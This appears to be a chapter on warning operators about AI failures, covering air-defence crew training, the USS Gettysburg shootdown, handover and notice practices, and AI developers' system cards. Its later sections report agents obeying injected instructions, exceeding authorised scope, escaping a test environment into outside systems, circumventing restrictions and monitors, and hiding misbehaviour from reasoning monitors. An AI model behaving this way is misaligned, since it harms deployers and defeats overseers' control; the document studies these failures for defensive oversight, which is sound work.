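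The next cases are ambiguous. The radar may pick up an aircraft that is already descending, so its history gives no cue. A real missile may descend steeply among returning aircraft. A false label may turn up in the middle of a session about something else. Crews should know that such cases will come up, but not when. Hawley and Mares found that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same people, who recognise it and start to play it like a game, so the unit needs a steady supply of new ones. New scenarios and instructors who have recently done the job themselves are the main cost of this kind of training.

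Team drills include the tactical director, a second battery and someone playing the airfield controller. Sometimes the controller doesn't answer. Sometimes both batteries show the same false label, which tests whether anyone asks for evidence from outside the classifier. The team also practises the plan's procedure for returning a launcher to service.

For refreshers, the unit adds an unannounced false label to its ordinary simulator sessions. None of the experiments above followed people long enough to show how often this should happen, so the unit can start with once a month and adjust the interval when scores begin to fall.

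Trainers need to choose the mix of cases carefully at every stage. A study by He and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's good advice after practising on reviews where the AI was wrong half the time. About half of the invented unit's missile labels are false in a light attack, but only about one in eleven is false in a heavy attack. Crews should practise in both conditions, and the trainer should tell them whenever a session contains more false labels than they would meet on duty.

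After each session, the trainer goes through the crew's decisions and explains why each was right or wrong. This includes correct decisions, because a crew that holds fire on everything will hold fire on a friendly aircraft without having learned anything useful.

### Scoring the drills

Each drill needs three measurements: whether the crew overrode a false label, whether it overrode a correct one, and how long it took. In this unit, an override is a hold. A hold on a friendly aircraft counts as correct only if the crew imposes it before the launch at 40 seconds. A hold on a real missile counts as a false override only if it lasts beyond 40 seconds. If the controller didn't answer and the crew kept holding as the plan requires, the delay is a fault in the plan, not a crew error.

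Suppose four crews each face 30 false missile labels and 30 correct ones. The last column uses the invented figures from the response plan, in which, on average, firing at a friendly aircraft kills 1.8 people and waiting until 60 seconds to launch against a missile causes one additional death.

| Crew | False labels overridden | Correct labels overridden | Right decisions | Expected deaths from the crew's errors |
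|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never holds fire | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 50% | 54 |
| Always holds fire | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 50% | 30 |
| Crew A | 27 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 70% | 20 |
| Crew B | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 85% | 14 |

A trainer who counted only missed false labels would rank the crew that always holds fire first, and crew A above crew B. Crew A caught only three more false labels out of 30 than crew B, which could easily be luck. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain the difference in their false overrides, 15 against 3.

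The ranking also depends on the attack. In the heavy attack, with 49 correct missile labels and 5 false ones, crew A's error rates would lead to about 25 deaths and crew B's to about 7. With a crew that never held fire, there would be 9. Crew A would therefore do more harm than a crew that had skipped the training, so drills have to include plenty of real missiles.

For times, the unit should record the slowest holds and the share that came after 40 seconds, as well as the average.

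A perfect score proves less than it seems to. Suppose a crew overrides all 30 false labels it meets. If its true miss rate were 10%, it would have a 0.9 chance of getting each one right, and the chance of getting all 30 right would be

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

That is unlikely but possible. The usual way to say this is that, with 95% confidence, the true miss rate is below about 10%. (A two-sided interval, like those given earlier for small trials, would reach 12%.) For other numbers of drills without a miss, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of drills. A crew would need 59 drills without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 5% of false labels, and 299 to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

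At five false labels a session, 30 drills take six sessions and 299 take sixty. Few units could manage sixty sessions for every crew, and the calculation also assumes that each drill is a new test, which isn't true if the crew has seen the scenario before. A unit can pool results across crews. Ten crews with 30 perfect drills each would show an average miss rate below about 1%, but one of those crews could still be missing one false label in ten.

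## Keeping procedures and crews up to date

Training prepares a crew for the system as it was when the lessons were written. Some faults last for months, such as the hypothetical classifier's trouble with steep descents, and these belong in the manual and in drills. Others come and go within a shift. If the voice line to the airfield fails mid-shift, the check in the response plan is unavailable, and nobody can revise the manual in time to tell the crew. They need to see the fault on the display or a status board, and to hear about it from the people they relieve.

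An intermittent fault has to go in both the rules for firing and on the status board. If an IFF set drops out several times a day, the rules should account for its unreliability as a lasting weakness, and the status board should show whether it is working now.

### The USS Gettysburg

Late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, the US Navy cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on two of the Navy's own F/A-18s as they came in to land on the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The crew of the second jet said the other missile missed them by one or two aircraft lengths. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the ships for hours. The Navy released a redacted investigation report in December 2025.

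*Gettysburg* was in charge of air and missile defence for the *carrier strike group*, the carrier and the ships and aircraft that operate with it. Besides IFF, the cruiser had Link 16, a data link that friendly units use to share their position and identity, and a network that pools radar data from several ships and aircraft. All three had known problems when the ship deployed, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an Indian Air Force officer's analysis based on the Navy's report. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day. In the last five hours before it, IFF failed and had to be reset five times.

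The operators on duty did not know that IFF wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. They also believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and had tagged the two jets "unknown". The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar plane overhead was also having trouble. *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks at 23:23, fired the first missile within about two minutes, and fired the second some 40 seconds later.

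The operators needed to know the state of their IFF because it affects how strongly a missing reply suggests a missile, and the display may look the same whether the set is working, intermittent or down. Suppose a working set gets a reply from 98 of every 100 friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply, so a missing reply is strong evidence of a missile. If the set is down half the time, the ratio falls to about two. If it is down altogether, the ratio is one, and a missing reply is no evidence of a missile.

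### Where the information stopped

Somebody aboard knew about the IFF faults, because they were recorded in the log. Shukla writes that the ship did not report that evening's five failures to the strike group, although the group's standing orders called for every US unit to have fully working IFF. Yet in his timeline, *Gettysburg* reported the loss of Link 16 at 18:15 the same evening, so the crew had a way to report faults and used it. One possible explanation is that a lost data link stays lost until someone restores it (this one took about three hours), while an IFF set that works again after a reset seems to have been fixed by the operator.

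The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship, while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. Other press accounts of the investigation agree that the watch did not know, but they don't mention a shift change. The handover probably explains why the operators were unaware, but only one newspaper reports it.

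Communication may also have failed earlier, between the software's developers and the ship. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers with the same Aegis combat system, claims that *Gettysburg* received software with faults that left some IFF, data-link and electronic warfare messages stuck in the system, and that nobody told the ship. He wrote before the Navy released its report and does not name his informants. At the release, a Navy officer said the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had turned up across the fleet. This supports Eyer's claim that the software had a fault, but does not show who knew about it beforehand. If he is right, the ship was not told about known faults, much like the Post Office branches that never saw Fujitsu's error log.

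Superiors also need to know about faults, because they can't forbid a mistake without knowing that a subordinate is likely to make one. The strike group used *command by negation*, under which a subordinate may act unless a superior forbids it. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the cruiser had reported a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The investigation, quoted in Air Force Times, found that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Shukla sensibly argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems all work, and that known faults in IFF and data links called for tighter control.

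### The other causes, and the captain's responsibility

Better information about IFF might not have been enough. *Gettysburg* had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to Shukla, members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air defence command at the briefing for that day's strike, and the cruiser's crew had a couple of printed slides that left out the plan for the defending fighters. When the Houthis hit back earlier than expected, the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defence, which surprised the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigation also found the crew relied too much on the ship's technology.

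U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser (people speaking up firmly enough to stop an error) and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the IFF or data-link faults. Someone who read only this summary would conclude that the remedy was better teamwork and would not think to ask how a watch learns that its equipment is down.

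The investigation held the captain, Justin Hodges, mainly responsible. It called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, and said that people at several levels could have prevented it. It found that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time. It also found that the captain could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his crew's weaknesses, but this doesn't establish how much he knew that night.

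That seems fair but incomplete. A captain is responsible for making sure the watch knows the state of its equipment, and eleven faults a day should have prompted a question. But the investigation also found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he had completed a standard two-year tour. The Navy blacked out any punishments.

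Navy officers told reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and had begun 15 combat training initiatives. It also set up an office to incorporate lessons from mishaps into future training. The Navy has not published figures showing whether watch teams now know when their IFF is down.

### Handing over the state of the system

Communication failures at shift change are an old problem. On the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha in 1988, the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift had not seen the paperwork and did not know the valve was missing, so they started the pump when the other one failed. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people.

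The best evidence that a structured handover helps comes from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) studied nine children's hospitals that taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed sequence: how ill the patient is, a summary, a to-do list, and what to do if the patient's condition changes. The receiving doctor then repeats the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. The study had no control group, and the hospitals introduced training, observation and written tools at the same time, so it can't show how much the read-back contributed.

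An air defence watch could follow the same sequence for each fault. For IFF, the outgoing operator might say: "IFF has failed five times since 18:00. The last reset was ten minutes ago. Tonight, a missing reply is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Ask the carrier's approach controller before you call anything hostile." The incoming operator repeats this and runs a test query against an aircraft they both know is friendly. The test matters because the outgoing operator may also be wrong about the set's condition.

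The display should show "asked, no reply" and "could not ask" as different results. Software that shows both as "unknown" hides the distinction that the operator most needs. If the developer can't change the display quickly, a handwritten board with the fault, the time of the last test and the changed rule will do in the meantime. The rule has to be included because a board that reads only "IFF degraded" leaves each operator to work out separately, under attack, what that implies.

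### Notices that inform and notices that require action

For lasting weaknesses, a deployer also has to decide how binding a notice should be. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and medicine have all separated notices that only inform from notices that require action.

| Notice | What it demands | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear information notice | The plant considers whether the problem applies to it. No specific action or reply | No reply to check, though inspectors can ask how the plant reviewed it |
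| US nuclear bulletin | The plant replies in writing by a date, and may have to say whether it has taken requested actions | The regulator reads the replies and can inspect |
| Aviation safety information bulletin | Nothing binding. It recommends | Usually no routine check |
| Airworthiness directive | A defined action by a deadline, without which the aircraft may not legally fly | The operator records how and when it complied, and the regulator can audit the records |
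| National Patient Safety Alert (England) | Defined actions by a deadline, with a senior leader overseeing them | The organisation declares completion on a central system, and the health care inspectorate can follow up |

The same problem can move from one class to the other. In January 2012 the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois lost one of the three phases of its outside power supply. The automatic protection did not detect the partial loss, so the plant stayed connected to the bad supply until operators worked out the fault and disconnected it by hand about eight minutes later. In March the NRC issued an information notice, which left each plant to decide whether the problem applied to it. In July it issued a bulletin requiring every operating plant to explain within 90 days how its design would cope with such a loss.

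Medicine has used binding notices for software problems. In December 2023 a National Patient Safety Alert warned that Euroking, a maternity records system, could let new entries overwrite older ones. Hospitals had about six months to consider whether the system met their needs and to make sure they had configured it safely. These actions are less specific than replacing a part, so one hospital could report them as completed after doing much less than another.

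A notice that requires action works best when an outsider can check that the action was completed. For example, a mechanic can confirm that a part was replaced by reading its part number. The FAA's first 737 MAX directive was weaker because it called for a manual revision, and a new page in a manual shows that someone inserted it, but not that pilots learned the procedure. Making a notice compulsory doesn't fix this weakness and can even hide it, because the deployer then has a record of full compliance.

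If every notice is binding and has a short deadline, staff will treat the urgent ones like the rest. A reasonable rule for a deployer is to require action only when the failure could kill someone and there is a definite action to take, and otherwise just to inform staff.

### The A320 directive of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, and injured passengers needed treatment after it diverted to Tampa. Airbus's analysis found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive, which took effect at 23:59 GMT the next day. From then on, operators had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft flew again. The only exception allowed up to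 three flights, without passengers, to a place where the airline could do the work.

The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft. The work took a few hours for most of them, and by 1 December Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed it.

The directive specified the part, the action, the deadline and the exception. It required nothing of the pilots, who could hardly be expected to prepare for a brief, uncommanded dive caused by corrupted data. Completion was also easy to verify by checking whether the computer had the approved software. Few deployers can ground their systems like this, but many could copy the form of the order: "No one uses version 4 in automatic mode after 18:00 on Friday. Version 3 remains approved."

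For most aircraft, the repair consisted of going back to the previous version of the software. The failure point had arrived with an update.

### When an update makes a warning wrong

Over time, users learn where an AI tends to err, and they override it there. Bansal, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2019) described in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* how this knowledge goes out of date when a developer releases a version that is more accurate overall but errs in different places. Users then doubt answers that are now right and accept new errors without checking them. In an experiment with online workers, an update of this kind made the human-AI team perform worse, even though the AI itself had improved.

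The authors proposed a measure of *compatibility*, which is the share of the cases that the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

They also showed that developers can train a new version to avoid new errors by penalizing mistakes on cases the old version handled correctly. This may make the new version somewhat less accurate overall.

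Take the invented classifier, which mislabels 5 of 500 friendly aircraft as missiles, 4 of them in steep descent. Suppose the crew has learned the cue and saves all 4, leaving 1 aircraft at risk. The developer then releases a version that mislabels only 3 of the 500, none of them in steep descent. All 3 enter radar range already low and fast, so their tracks have no earlier history and the crew's cue never appears. The update therefore raises the number of aircraft at risk from 1 to 3.

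A deployer would not have noticed the problem from the compatibility score. The new version still gets right 492 of the 495 aircraft that the old version got right, a score of 99.4%. When errors are rare, nearly any update looks compatible. A deployer should therefore ask for a list of new errors. Here, that list would include all three of the new version's mistakes, because the old version made none of them.

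Later research has confirmed that such errors are common in machine learning. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong, Kundu and colleagues (2021) found that updated image classifiers got some cases wrong that the old ones had got right, even when overall accuracy rose. They called these errors *negative flips*. Xie, Lai, Xiong and colleagues (2021) reported the same for language software in *Regression Bugs Are in Your Model!* The evidence about people is more limited. The vessel-classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that people are slow to adjust when an aid changes, but the participants were not experienced operators. An experienced crew might notice the change sooner, or years of habit might make them keep to the old rule for longer.

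A warning can become harmful even when an update only improves the system. If the new version had fixed the steep-descent fault and added no errors, crews following the old notice would have kept holding fire on steep tracks, even though nearly all of those tracks would now be labeled correctly. The problem is more acute with commercial AI models when their developers update them without the deployer asking.

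### A routine for upkeep

Each failure point needs one owner, as in the one-page record. The whole set of notices also needs one owner, who in the invented unit is the chief of operations. If the developer, the training officer and the watch commander can each issue a notice, an operator may receive two conflicting notices and have no way to tell which is current.

The owner should review each update before anyone installs it. The owner asks the developer to run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks and list the cases where the new one is wrong and the old one was right. The owner then decides whether each current notice still holds. If the developer can't supply the comparison, the unit can run its own recordings through both versions, which will at least cover the faults its crews already know about.

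Every notice takes effect at a stated time, preferably the start of a shift, and names the software version it applies to. The version matters when a unit updates its batteries one at a time, because two crews on the same network may need opposite advice about the same label. Where possible, the unit should update all its batteries together.

Before that time, operators show that they can carry out the notice's instructions. Ethiopian Airlines could not tell from its tablet system whether pilots had understood the information about MCAS, and signatures would have been little better as evidence. In a better test, which takes five minutes, the supervisor shows the operator a false label on a simulator, watches whether they hold fire within 12 seconds, and asks what they would do if the airfield didn't answer. Anyone who fails gets more practice and doesn't take that post until they pass. If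 several people fail on the same step, the owner should suspect that the notice is at fault.

An outdated notice has to come down from the console, the binder and the briefing slides at the same time. Expiry dates help prevent clutter, but a notice should never lapse automatically while the fault continues. By the expiry date, the owner should have to renew, revise or withdraw the notice, and operators should be told which. A withdrawal is as much an instruction as the original warning, for example, "Withdrawn: version 5 no longer mislabels steep descents. Stop holding fire on this cue."

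Finally, operators need a quick way to report a new failure, including one that went away after a reset. Counting resets would have made the problems with the *Gettysburg*'s IFF hard to overlook. A unit could set a limit on resets of the same equipment, say three in a shift. If the count exceeded that limit, the watch would have to tell the next level of command and change the firing rule, even if the equipment was working at that moment.

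Whoever receives the report should reply with what they found and what will change, even if nothing will change yet. People who hear nothing may stop reporting or take the matter elsewhere. After the Red Sea shootdown, details from the aircrew appeared on social media before the Navy had published anything. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent another shootdown.

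## What AI developers tell the people who run their systems

A *language model* is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers, summaries or computer code on request. An *agent* is a language model that also acts through software tools, for example by sending emails, editing files or buying things. The companies that develop these models test them for failures and publish many of the results. But they usually don't know what work a customer will give the model, or who will supervise it.

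Suppose an insurer uses an agent to deal with emails about claims. OpenAI or Anthropic is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the claims handler who supervises the agent is the operator. A software company may also be involved, if it built the agent from the developer's model. Other documents may use "operator" differently. Anthropic uses it for a business that builds a product on its model, and the EU's AI Act uses it for almost every company in the supply chain.

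Some agents work with no operator present. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a software developer who gave Anthropic's model a large engineering task and "let it run overnight, unattended". The model worked for over 18 hours. An operator who checks the work in the morning can reject the result, but is too late to prevent what the agent did overnight.

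Developers report known failures mainly in a *system card*, a document that describes how they tested a model before release and what they found. System cards are long. VentureBeat counted 212 pages in the one for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Unlike Fujitsu's error log, a system card is public, but claims handlers will not read it, so the insurer has to pick out the relevant parts and rewrite them.

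AI developers write some of their most specific instructions for the model rather than for any person. OpenAI gives its agents a *confirmation policy*, which sets out when they must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The claims handler sees only the resulting request for approval.

### Three failures in the September documents

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the safety of its model GPT-6 Astra in seven points, most of which compare it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One point is that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of coding tasks. That helps a deployer choose between the two models, but an operator also needs to know how often Astra was flagged. The overview does not mention the risk that the model will invent facts, which is probably the best-known failure of language models.

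The full report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has much more. Here is what its test results would supply to someone filling in a record for each failure:

| Failure | Condition | Rate in the tests | Cue | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | The model needs to search, but the search tool isn't working | About a tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of failing to mention the problem | None | None |
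| Obeying hidden instructions | The agent reads material that an attacker has planted | An estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | None | None |
| Exceeding authorised scope | Instructions for a hard security task don't mention internet access | 60 of 499 simulated runs, against 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out | Often a request for permission | Implied: state the limit |

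OpenAI also tested Astra for invented facts, using ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged an error. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, and it rightly warns against treating the results as rates in ordinary use. The insurer therefore still can't tell whether to expect an invented policy clause in one letter out of 20 or one out of 20,000. In its account of the test, OpenAI also doesn't identify the subjects or types of question on which Astra errs most.

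The broken search tool is more useful, because a deployer could turn it into a cue by showing on screen whether a search actually ran. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions that its own products include to discourage such deception, so a company that builds directly on the model should write its own instructions.

An agent that reads an email or a web page may obey instructions hidden in it, a problem known as *prompt injection*. The 8.5% comes from Gray Swan, a security company, which tried 1,810 selected attacks; the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%. In OpenAI's own automated test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. The two results look far apart partly because one counts single attacks and the other gives the attacker 15 tries. The chance that the insurer's agent will go wrong on a given email also depends on how many of its emails contain an attack, so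 neither result measures that chance.

Figures from different developers are even harder to compare. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the success rate of Gray Swan's attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, while OpenAI puts it at 27.0%, so the attacks or the settings evidently differed. This makes it hard to compare the article's figure for Claude Opus 5, 2.0% within 15 attempts, with Astra's 8.5%.

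The rate also depends on how the deployer sets the model up. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without those two protections, the rate was 3.7%. (No successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.) The variation was wider for Opus 4.6, now several versions old. VentureBeat reports that attacks never succeeded in 200 attempts in one coding environment, while in a system that worked through a graphical screen, with safeguards on, the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. An insurer that uses a figure for the wrong setup will be badly misinformed, even if the figure is accurate.

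The most usable result on exceeding scope comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose findings OpenAI includes in the card. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which other language models simulated the outside world. Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 0.4% when they more explicitly ruled it out. This suggests that deployers can reduce such attacks by stating explicitly when internet access is not allowed, though OpenAI presents the result as a finding and not as advice. The institute cautions that Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so its behaviour with real systems may differ.

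The institute also found that Astra often asked for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. Deployers should therefore make sure that the system can't treat an out-of-office reply as approval.

OpenAI's other figures on scope range from 19% to 0.063%. In 19% of runs, Astra looked for another way to do the task after meeting a barrier such as a refusal of access, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work that OpenAI designed to be confusing, about 3% of Astra's runs ended in an outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak. The lowest figure, 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, comes from replaying coding tasks set by OpenAI's own staff. It is the closest of the three to a rate in ordinary use, but OpenAI says it doesn't directly measure safety outside the company.

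That count may also be too low. The monitoring software flagged misbehaviour based on Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that this reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. The software could have missed some misbehaviour, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

Anthropic's summaries for Claude Opus 5.5 are comparative too. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models" to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed its boundaries, and as more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection. The executive summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) also reports that in tests of coding and computer use, without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. The insurer can use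 this result to decide who should have access to the agent, but it doesn't help the claims handler recognise a bad answer.

### Pausing a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a failure and the company's response, which was close to a full response plan. A limited number of staff had been using a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it was instructed to post results only on the company's internal chat, but the public project it was working on asked for results on a public website. The model got past a restriction and posted them on the website. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour.

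OpenAI paused access to the model, used the failures to write new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and decides whether to continue. The operator therefore has a cue, a record to check and the authority to decide. As in the plan for the invented classifier, the pause comes before the check.

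OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account.

OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay or for false alarms, although it says it had to tune the first version to interrupt people less. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it failed only because it timed out. It would have counted as a near miss in a record that rates events by their worst credible result, though perhaps little was running there. The person who decides whether to continue also wants the task finished, so a deployer might prefer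 to give that decision to someone else when the stakes are high.

The response also had a gap. The next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, including in tests and training. A deployer that fixes a failure in one place should check where else the same model is running.

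### What a deployer can do

The insurer can start with permissions. Some of the behaviour OpenAI flagged in its simulation involved credentials. For example, Astra used a password-like key without asking. Astra was also flagged for searching for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though serious flags fell by about half. It is safest to assume that an agent may use any credential it can reach. An agent that drafts replies to claimants doesn't need access to the payments system, and withholding that access protects the insurer even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

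The next measure is approval, which becomes less reliable the more often people are asked for it. Suppose the agent asks a claims handler for approval 100 times a day and one request in 500 is harmful. The handler will see one harmful request every five days, and approving everything will be right 99.8% of the time. Examining each request properly for 30 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, which few people will keep up. If the insurer requires approval only for the five actions a day that nobody can undo, the work takes two and a half minutes. If all the harmful requests are among those five, one in 25 is harmful, which is frequent enough for the handler to keep checking.

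In OpenAI's office tests, the confirmation policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of data leaks stayed about the same (4.3% and 4.5%). A plausible explanation is that a model has no reason to ask before sending a message it doesn't recognise as a leak.

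Software can take over some routine approvals. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks unsafe ones. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic has added a similar screen for coding agents, along with a *sandbox* (a closed-off area where the agent works) that a customer's security team can inspect. The agent has to accept the reviewer's refusal. In a test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, while Astra did not try to in any run.

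Logs should record what the agent read, what it did, who approved it and which model version was running. They are of little use unless somebody reads them. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic reviewed the transcripts of its own security tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

The insurer should practice pausing the agent before it needs to, because if the agent stops halfway through sending 400 letters, someone has to find out which ones were sent. Rolling back can mean undoing the agent's changes, which works for files but not for sent emails. It can also mean returning to the previous model, which works only while the developer still offers it.

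A notice to the claims handlers might then read:

> The agent reads customers' emails and attachments, and it may follow instructions hidden in them. If it proposes anything the claim does not call for, such as sending a file to a new address, press Pause, then read the original email. If the claim does not explain the action, leave the agent paused and call the duty manager. We do not yet know how often this happens here. Report every case, including ones that turn out to be harmless.

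### Disclosure rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires much of this for *high-risk* systems, which include AI that selects job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or sets health insurance prices. An agent that only drafts replies to claimants would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to purely military systems such as the invented classifier.

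Article 13 requires the *provider*, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create a risk. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect logs. Such instructions come close to the one-page record of a failure point.

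Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

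But none of the three articles expressly requires anyone to measure how long a real operator takes to respond. A provider could describe a stop button in good faith without knowing whether a person would reach it before the harm occurred.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU amended the Act in July (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

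The United States has narrower rules for medicine. Since January 2025, a federal rule called HTI-1 has required makers of certified health-record software to give users access to 31 items about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, uses to avoid, known limitations, measured performance and update schedule. A doctor could look up whether a tool that predicts sepsis suits a particular kind of patient, but the rule doesn't require the software to display that information unprompted at the bedside.

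In December 2025 the office responsible for HTI-1 proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove these disclosure requirements, among other changes meant to reduce the burden on software makers. A proposal doesn't end a requirement, so a hospital that relies on the disclosures should check whether a final rule has taken effect. Whether or not one has, the hospital could write the same items into its contracts.

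The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance in January 2025 for medical devices that use AI. It recommends that labelling explain how the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, how well it performed, and its known risks and limitations. The guidance does not bind manufacturers. The FDA can also authorise certain future changes to a device in advance, and recommends that the labelling tell users that these updates may change how the device performs.

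### Broad use and frequent updates

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping their warnings general. The same model may write poems, legal letters and payroll programs, and no developer can measure an error rate for every use. Citing its long-running model, OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Detailed warnings about prompt injection could also help attackers.

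Figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the card for Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and the one for Opus 5.5 sixty days later. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to correct health scores produced by a faulty test set-up. An answer may not even come from the model an operator selected, because Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8.

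Developers have a much stronger case for leaving out failure rates than for leaving out the conditions that make failures more likely. OpenAI can't know how often the insurer's agent will meet a vague instruction, but it does know that whether the instructions mentioned internet access made a large difference in one set of tests. It could include that in a one-page list for deployers without describing any attack. The insurer could then measure how often the condition occurs in its own emails.

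Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider and must write the Article 13 instructions itself. That division of duties seems fair, provided the original developer passes on what it knows. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations.

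Frequent updates are a poor reason to leave out specific warnings. A developer already runs many of the same tests on the old and new models, so it could list what got worse at the top of the release notes. The Astra card reports the increase in credential searching in one short sentence after a list of improvements.

The insurer can keep using the same model version where the developer allows it, and test each new version on a few hundred past emails, including some with planted instructions, much as the air defence unit does with its recorded tracks. If new mistakes appear, the insurer can stay with the old version until it has a new notice ready or the developer withdraws the old version.
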